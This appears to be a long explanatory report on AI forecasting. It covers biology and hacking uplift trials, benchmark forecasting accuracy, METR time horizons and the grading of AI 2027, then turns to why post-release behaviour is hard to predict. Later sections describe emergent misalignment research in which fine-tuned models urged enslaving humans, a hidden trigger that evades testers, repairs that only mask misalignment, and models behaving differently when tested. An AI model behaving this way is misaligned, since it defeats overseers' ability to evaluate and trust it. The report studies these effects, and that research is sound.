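The trial is less decisive about how much the models helped. The forecasters expected people with models to succeed 2.25 times as often as those without, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Some results suggested a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and people with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled the tasks,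 which estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many people also used the models in limited ways, and 40% never uploaded a photograph. But using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells.

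A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), attributes more of the failures to the models. It draws on the participants' notebooks and conversations from the DNA task, where they first had to choose the right pieces and a method of joining them. The original study counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve finished the task, so the success rate at the bench might have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% on the original count that made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

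*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Developers are trying to make their tests more like everyday work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks because existing benchmarks, built around images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

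Trials with people are too slow to keep up with new models. The biology trial needed four people working on it for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a similar trial of AI help with hacking, had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026, so it also tested models that developers have since replaced. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks, which testers can run on every new model, still indicate what people can do with those models.

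## Whether forecasts of capabilities have improved since 2022

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to forecast how AI models would score on benchmarks, then checked the forecasts against the results. The first forecasts were far too low. Later ones came closer, but the questions and the forecasters changed, so smaller errors don't necessarily mean greater skill.

A fair comparison needs a naive baseline and forecasts made the same length of time before the result. One simple measure is the forecast's error divided by the error of a forecast of no change. If the best score rises from 40% to 60% and a forecaster predicted 55%, the forecast missed by 5 points and the no-change forecast by 20, so the ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was no more accurate than assuming no progress.

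### The first contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. They had to predict the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks tested language models: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The other two tested vision. These were the forecasts for June 2022:

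| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters' error was 0.87 times the error from assuming no change. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress. He also paid a second group, chosen for its good record, to forecast MATH. It gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% in 2026, but models passed 50% in 2022.

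The forecast for the best score on MATH was 12.7%, and most of its error came from one model. Minerva, which was fine-tuned on mathematical text, raised the best score from 7% to 50%, and its developers published the result on the forecast's target date. A day earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which did better than the previous round. He scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so he had been slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did a little better than he did. A comment under his *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gives a median forecast of 83% for MMLU, compared with GPT-4's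 score of 86.4%.

Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time but were far off on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt had calculated was already possible by combining two existing models.

Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts. For MATH, he had listed several possible sources of improvement and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 18. Most of the sources he listed contributed, but he forgot that larger models are usually trained on more text. He also hadn't considered that the next record might come from a model with less specialized training than the last. The new record-holder, a version of GPT-4, had been fine-tuned on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva, the previous record-holder. These two mistakes pushed the forecast in opposite directions,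 so their effects partly canceled out.

The result also depended on the rules. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code. This score wouldn't have counted even if it had come earlier, because the contest's designers had assumed that systems would have no calculator. A forecaster who expected 85% would have been right about what the technology could do but still wrong under the contest's rules.

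### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to predict threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute reports how much probability the two groups had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

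| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress every time, the superforecasters by a wider margin. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, and Minerva reached 50% at about the time they made that forecast. They later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt quotes one participant who cited Steinhardt's first contest as a warning "to not underestimate future progress."

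Caution about technology in general doesn't explain these errors, because the same people were much too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Experts expected the machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate and probably beat the no-change algorithm, but there was no sign that it beat the trend algorithm. These results are little evidence about AI benchmarks in particular, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On MATH and MMLU, a forecast of no change from 2022 would have been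 badly wrong.

Participants in the tournament were also forecasting benchmark scores for 2024, about two years ahead, compared with one year for Steinhardt's questions. Their larger errors therefore don't show that they were worse forecasters.

### The 2025 survey

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which 421 people predicted the best results at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which runs a newsletter about AI, recruited most of them through the newsletter and social media. Five of the questions were about benchmarks:

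| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.77 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.04 |

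On RE-Bench's scale, which isn't a percentage, 0 is the performance of the code that the model starts with and 1 is that of a human expert.

The median forecast was more accurate than a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks. On the four with percentage scores, it missed by 10 points on average, while a no-change forecast would have missed by 30. The no-change forecast uses the scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, but some people answered before that, when the best scores were 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath.

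The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty well. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges did, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, though this doesn't show that the ranges were narrow enough to be useful. In 2022, both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, perhaps partly because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could give on some questions.

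The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some forecasters reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so might attract scrutiny.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Forecasters argued that companies train hard for this test, that its tasks suit reasoning models, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the range. Epoch AI agrees with these arguments and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't go higher. One possible reason is that all the models it has run on the benchmark have together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve more than that to score 88%.

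The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Forecasts made before o3 were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. The overall median fell between the two, almost exactly on the result. The starting point was also uncertain, because OpenAI got the 24% in its own test of o3, while Epoch AI's highest result for the same model was 18.7%.

### How much of the improvement is real

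The error ratio on MATH in the first contest was 0.87, and four of the five ratios in 2025 were under 0.5. Some of this improvement must come from differences in who took part. Steinhardt's first contest attracted 60 to 70 forecasters for each benchmark, and the average payout was about $20 per question. The 2025 survey drew people with a strong interest in AI, half of whom expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. People with that view are unlikely to predict slow progress on a benchmark.

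Expecting fast progress doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. In the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly lower than people who expected them later, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Forecasters may also have learned to guess higher than feels reasonable. This was good advice after the experience with MATH, but it works only when a benchmark has plenty of room to rise. In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress in which the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The forecast missed by 10.5 points, more than four times the 2.5-point error of a no-change forecast.

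Forecasts about AI weren't always too low, even before 2022. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasts for MATH and MMLU were unusually bad, so a comparison that starts with them makes later forecasters look better.

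Changes to the benchmarks make the comparison even less precise. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecasting period, and about 10% of its tasks depend on live websites. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result covers one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, so the best model at the end of 2025 may have exceeded the forecast by more than the table shows.

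Forecasters have probably become somewhat better at predicting scores on named benchmarks a year ahead. On most benchmarks they now do much better than a forecast of no change, and their ranges are about as wide as they should be. But errors of 10 to 20 points are still common. Forecasts are usually too low for tests on which models have only begun to improve, and too high for tests on which scores are already near the maximum.

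### Extending a trend

An average over many tests should be easier to forecast than any one of them, and two organizations publish measures that people can extrapolate. METR plots each model's 50% time horizon against its release date. The points lie roughly on a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, so METR describes progress by the time the horizon takes to double:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

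A forecast of a future model's time horizon can be made by starting from the horizon of a model released today and assuming it doubles at a fixed rate. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for all models since 2019, but only 89 days for models since 2024.

Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, tests both figures. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes when it came out in August 2025, about 182 days earlier. A doubling time of 196 days predicts a horizon of 6.8 hours for Opus 4.6, and a doubling time of 89 days predicts 14.7 hours. METR's estimate was about 12 hours. Both forecasts were closer to it than the 3.6 hours predicted by assuming no change, and the faster trend was the closest. The comparison isn't exact, because METR has changed its method since then in a way that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

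The prediction that time horizons would grow exponentially has held up better than the estimated growth rate. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, are around four months. Over a year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6, four months multiplies it by 8, and 89 days multiplies it by 17. Forecasters who agree that the trend will continue can therefore differ almost fivefold in their predictions for next year's models.

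An individual forecaster did no better on the same quantity. In mid-January 2026, they made predictions for the whole year, and by early March the one for the 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative to them (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

Forecasts of time horizons are getting harder to check. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range. An estimate can also depend heavily on how METR treats cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

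The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, has been steadier. An Epoch analysis with data up to December 2025 found that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before April 2024. GPT-5 had an index of 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months later with 167:

| Method | Forecast for September 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 150 | 17 |
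| Trend before April 2024 (about 8 points a year) | 159 | 8 |
| Trend since April 2024 (about 15 points a year) | 166 | 1 |

An error of one point makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because the 15-point trend already included the last months of 2025, so only about nine of the 13 months were a true forecast. Progress is also uneven. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published in August, put the index at 161, about 4 points below the same trend. Within weeks, GPT-6 Astra took it slightly above the trend.

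For aggregate measures, extending the recent trend works well over a year or so. Forecasters haven't needed much skill, and the accuracy has come mostly from having several years of data. The main danger is a change of slope. Both trends became steeper around 2024, so forecasts that extended the earlier lines would have been too low.

Extrapolation did badly at predicting AI companies' revenue, which is harder to measure than a benchmark score. The 2025 survey asked for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year, and many respondents assumed it would double or triple, as they thought it had before. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained it.

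### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* predicts many quantities at once, including benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and how much AI speeds up AI research. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to make it as plausible as they could at that level of detail. The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so he at least thought it was about as likely to be too fast as too slow.

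The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario, grades it by comparing its pace with that of actual progress. If the scenario has some quantity doubling in six months and it actually takes nine, reality is moving at 67% of the scenario's pace. In February 2026, the team estimated that the quantities in the scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

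The figure of 65% depends on several choices:

- The team averaged within each category before averaging the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the team didn't want to dominate the result.
- METR's 80% time horizon (the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time) moved at 1.04 times the scenario's pace according to a corrected version of the team's model. The chart that the team originally shared contained an error, and measured against that chart, the pace was 0.66. A strict scorer would use the chart, since that was the forecast people saw.
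- Revenue was slightly ahead. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion. But its $500 billion valuation came in October, four months after the scenario had it.
- The speedup of AI research was well behind, mainly because the team now thinks that it had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025.

In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, with about 75% as a working figure. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the team had dropped some of the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The SWE-bench Verified forecast, one of the worst misses, was among those dropped.

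The scenario has done reasonably well as a forecast. It got the direction right on nearly everything and predicted progress that was too fast by perhaps a third. But this result comes from a self-assessment, including the choice of what to measure and how to combine the measurements. Growth at 0.75 times the predicted pace also leaves a rapidly growing quantity far below its forecast after a few years. A quantity that was predicted to double 12 times but doubled only nine times is at an eighth of the predicted level.

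### Dates of new abilities

Forecasters have been least accurate at predicting when models will first be able to do something. These questions have no score to extrapolate, and a small error about the pace of progress can shift the predicted date by years.

Some people have predicted capabilities too early. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public claims and checks them. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. None of this happened, though Musk's prediction is hard to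 grade because models are much better at some tasks than others. Somebody found these claims interesting enough to write down, so they probably make typical forecasts look bolder than they were.

Other forecasters expected abilities to arrive later than they did. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the middle of the year, the forecaster thought this prediction had clearly failed, but the outcome turned out to be more ambiguous.

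The 2025 survey provides a small test of probability forecasts. OpenAI rated the risk from its models in several areas as low, medium, high or critical, and forecasters estimated the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025. The ratings partly track capabilities. For example, a high rating for chemical and biological weapons required a model that could meaningfully help people with only basic training, or help an expert develop a new kind of threat. The median forecast was 60% for a rise in the cybersecurity rating, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the score from answering 50% every time.

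Three questions can't show much, and OpenAI decides its own ratings, so forecasters also had to guess how the company would apply its rules. But many of them did underestimate the models' abilities. They doubted that models would be able to help non-experts in this way, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 probably could.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record. It makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them afterwards. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The predictions cover all of AI, including business and politics, and some are much harder than others, so the hit rate doesn't show whether its forecasts of capabilities have improved.

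The most recent forecasts have also changed the most. In February 2026, Lifland's median date for full automation of coding was in the early 2030s and Kokotajlo's was 2029. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi's commentary on the reaction, quotes Lifland as moving his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at only about 4%.

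In August, the speedup of AI research was further behind *AI 2027* than any other measure that its writers graded by pace. If METR is right, a closely related measure is now five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in about three months may reflect faster progress, but it may also reflect how poor the earlier estimates were. Even METR's new estimate ranges from a modest speedup to a tripling.

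Forecasts of when AI will reach particular capabilities have shown no clear improvement since 2022. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues now expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that it will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so if companies or governments do, events won't fairly test these forecasts.

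## Why behavior after release is harder to predict

Forecasts of when models will reach new abilities have been poor, but forecasters can at least study the scores of earlier models. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot will treat people after release has less evidence. The conversations haven't happened yet, other companies will write many of the chatbot's instructions, and the developer's own tests may be misleading. The uncertainty begins in training, because a low loss doesn't determine how the model will behave.

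### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues traced many failures of released systems to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Two equations with three unknowns have the same problem. If x + y + z = 6 and x = y, then (1, 1, 4) and (3, 3, 0) are both solutions, so the equations don't determine z.

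D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure. A program for diagnosing skin lesions learned from photographs in which doctors had inked around lesions they thought were cancerous, and came to rely on the ink. Any model that did as well as possible on those photographs would use the ink, so a researcher who noticed the ink could have predicted the failure. When a procedure is underspecified, two models trained on the same data may fail in different ways, and researchers can't tell from the data which failure to expect.

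To look for underspecification, the researchers trained copies of the same system and changed only details that left the ordinary test score the same, such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which check behavior that the ordinary score leaves out. A stress test might compare accuracy on different groups of patients, add noise to photographs, or change an irrelevant detail of the input. Copies with equal ordinary scores differed on the stress tests in every application the researchers studied, including medical imaging, language and health records. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), researchers trained sets of models to do equally well on familiar data and differently on unfamiliar data. They warn that even a good result on unfamiliar data may be an accident.

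These systems were much smaller than today's chatbots, but there is newer evidence from large language models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on code with security flaws and measured how much worse they then behaved on unrelated subjects than copies fine-tuned on secure code. They did this twice per model with different random seeds, and three of the models got significantly worse with one seed but not the other. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.99 points below its secure-code copy with one seed and 2.06 points below it with the other, on a ten-point scale. Part of the inconsistency comes from where the threshold for significance falls, since a drop of 1.02 points in another model counted as significant. Still, nobody could have told from the training data which of Llama's two results to expect.

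Underspecification makes it hard to forecast behavior before training. Developers can still test the one model that training produced, provided that the tests cover the behavior that matters.

### Narrow training with broad effects

When developers use post-training to change particular traits, other traits can change too. The most studied example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

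Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, found the effect by accident and published it in February 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they had been studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. After they fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, although the word "risk" never appeared in the training data. They next fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer that contained a security flaw. The examples did not label the code as insecure.

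The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its own code out of 100, it gave 15. It rated its alignment with human values at 40, which made them suspect that something else had changed. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training. But when they asked it innocuous questions about philosophy, boredom or marriage, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or suggested poisoning a husband.

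The researchers compared several kinds of training to find the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GPT-4o) | Almost never misaligned |
| Insecure code, not labeled as insecure | Misaligned 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% on a larger set |
| Secure code | No comparable effect |
| Insecure code that the user had requested for teaching | Little or no effect |
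| Compliance with harmful requests | Malicious far less often than after insecure code |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request | Misaligned only when the trigger appeared |
| Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 | Misaligned |

The secure-code result shows that fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the effect. The teaching result suggests that the flaws aren't enough either, and that it matters whether the answer harms an unsuspecting user. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither control showed the effect, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the teaching version removed most of the effect. The trigger experiment, described in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, is the most worrying for anyone who relies on tests, because a tester who didn't know the trigger would have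 found a normal model.

The best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's group chose after seeing the results, because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the 48 questions the group had fixed in advance gave about 6%, less than a third of that rate.

Other kinds of data produce a stronger effect. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and Quanta Magazine reports that the models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on the same three subjects with 168 questions on other subjects, each asked eight times. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned.

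Researchers don't agree on the explanation. OpenAI's researchers found evidence that models pick up many personas in pretraining and that fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice strengthens a toxic one. Others put more weight on the intent that the data implies, or on the training process. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the evidence for each account comes from different models and data, so nobody can yet test the accounts against each other.

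OpenAI's researchers also found that further fine-tuning could reverse the effect, but this repair may only hide it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless replies. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard questions. When they added standing instructions about coding, which resembled the original training data, it gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. A developer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that the repair had worked.

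### Whether researchers could have predicted it

Betley and colleagues hadn't predicted the effect. Before publishing, they showed AI safety researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, reported that the respondents found the real results highly surprising. The survey is good evidence because the respondents answered before they knew which results were real. But they rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so researchers can't calculate a Brier score or compare the respondents with a naive baseline.

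Some safety researchers have since said the effect was what they would have expected, because they have believed for years that training generalizes in strange ways. That belief fits the result, but it would have fit many other results equally well, including a model that developed an odd moral principle or became obsessed with predicting text. It correctly predicts that surprises will happen, but it would not have given a developer a reason to check a coding model for hostility to humans in particular.

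Researchers have found some regularities since then. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Across 13 models, its strength had a correlation of 0.67 with model size, which accounts for a little under half of the variation. The effect also came late in training, after models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of seven cases, stopping early could avoid the problem while keeping at least 90% of the skill. A laboratory that fine-tunes a large model on flawed code today would know what to look for. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the effect was foreseeable from the original model's internal representations, and other researchers have tried to forecast side effects from the training data.

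### How much of the effect is measurement

In most of these studies, a second language model judges the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judges and different rules for what counts as misaligned, and the share of answers rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also object that many studies use about 50 questions or fewer, and that the judge's instructions often include leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful."

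In their most interesting experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on two harmless datasets, one of unpopular opinions about art and design and one of toilet humor. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after the first dataset and 4.5% after the second. Betley and colleagues also found a rate of 5.9% on their larger set of questions, but they used different models and scoring, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, some of the misalignment that researchers attribute to malicious training data may come from training on unusual data of any kind.

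Domingues and colleagues found a result that seems to conflict with this. They tested eight models and 13 datasets on 3,202 questions, and fine-tuned control models on the same prompts with well-behaved answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment. The results probably differ because the studies used different controls, since ordinary good answers are much closer to what a chatbot already produces than strange opinions are. Domingues and colleagues list the odd-opinion data among the causes of emergent misalignment, while Gupta and colleagues use it as a baseline. Either way, the effect is hard to predict, because a developer who inspected the odd-opinion data for harmful content would have found none.

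Domingues and colleagues also found that models that misbehave at the same overall rate can do so in different ways. For example, one may flatter users more and another may give more dangerous advice. A correct forecast of the overall rate would still leave a developer unprepared for the kind of misbehavior.

Other researchers question how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this depended mostly on the length of the training responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of their 12 open models. An earlier study by Dickson found misalignment rates well under 1% in open models.

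The effect occurs in some large models, and its size depends heavily on the model, the data and the scoring. This sensitivity matters as much for predictability as the average size of the effect. Pretraining loss barely changes when a developer uses a different seed or slightly longer responses, but these experiments suggest that behavior can change a good deal.

### The argument that a model alone doesn't determine behavior

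Suppose that a developer knew exactly how a model had turned out. Its behavior in use would still depend on the instructions, tools and people around it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turned this into an argument in May 2026. They write

B = f(M, S, C)

where B is deployed behavior and M is the model's parameters. S is what they call the scaffolding, meaning the instructions, memory, tools and screen design that a company puts around the model. C is the context: who uses the system, for what, and who supervises it.

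The argument runs as follows:

1. Deployed behavior depends on M, S and C.
2. Two products can use the same M, differ in S or C, and behave differently.
3. A test of M alone must give the same result for both products, because they contain the same M.
4. So such a test can't reveal which behavior a product will have, unless S and C are "fixed or assumed irrelevant."
5. In real use, S and C usually aren't fixed, and they do matter.
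6. So nobody can infer deployed behavior from tests of the model alone.

Consider two clinical systems built on the same model. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, system A returns the model's first answer. System B has the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Only B behaves as a careful clinic would want, but testing the shared model can't reveal this difference, because it comes from how each system uses the model.

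The logic is valid, and steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. The argument depends mainly on steps 4 and 5 and on what "infer" means. The conclusion follows if "infer" means to deduce with certainty, but not if it means to estimate. A car's fuel consumption depends on the car, the driver and the road, but a buyer can still learn something from its official figure. Similarly, a test of M could greatly narrow the range of likely behavior without fixing it.

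The honesty tests in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* give a rough idea of how much knowing the model narrows the range of likely behavior. The gap between gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick was about three times as large as the Code World Model's gain from adding instructions to be honest to S. A forecaster who knew only the model would have done much better than one who knew nothing. Other changes to S, such as giving a model access to email, could matter far more.

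Vishwarupe and colleagues found evidence that a prompt's effect depends on the model, which is a stronger claim than the formula makes. They gave three leading models four kinds of instructions, ranging from none to a detailed prompt telling the model to help users check its answers. People then scored 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. The detailed prompt raised one model to the top score on helping users check its answers and had no measurable effect on another. A developer therefore can't measure a prompt's effect on one model and add it to another model's score, but has to test each combination of model and prompt. The study averaged only 15 transcripts per combination, but a difference between no effect and the maximum effect is too large to be noise.

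Nobody can test M alone, because every test supplies some instructions and questions, even if they are just the defaults. Testers observe f(M, S₀, C₀), where S₀ and C₀ are the laboratory conditions, but they want to know f(M, S, C). The gap between the two may be small or large. A company that runs its own chatbot chose S itself, so it can test the whole product, and it can approximate next month's C with last month's conversations, as deployment simulation does. For a fixed product with a stable group of users, the condition in step 4 nearly holds. This is consistent with the researchers' recommendation to test systems instead of models.

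The argument is strongest against a company that sells access to a model, or publishes its parameters, and then makes claims about the products that other people will build with it. The company doesn't know S or C, so it would be overreaching to conclude that those products will be safe because the model passed its safety tests.

The same argument applies to capabilities, since GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness. So the formula alone can't explain why behavior is less predictable than capability. A capability test usually measures how well a model can do with a good setup, and engineers search for that setup. Deployed behavior includes what happens with bad setups, careless users and people trying to cause trouble, which engineers can't choose.

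The tests that developers use most often also don't cover much of S and C. Vishwarupe and colleagues asked trained coders to examine 16 benchmarks. None of the benchmarks scored whether a model's answer helps the user check it, though a doctor or an accountant would depend on that.

### Tests that models recognize

Models can detect differences between laboratory conditions and real use. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has said that models behave differently in tests than in use and that this is "not a coincidence," according to *Is AI heading into dangerous territory?* in The News International.

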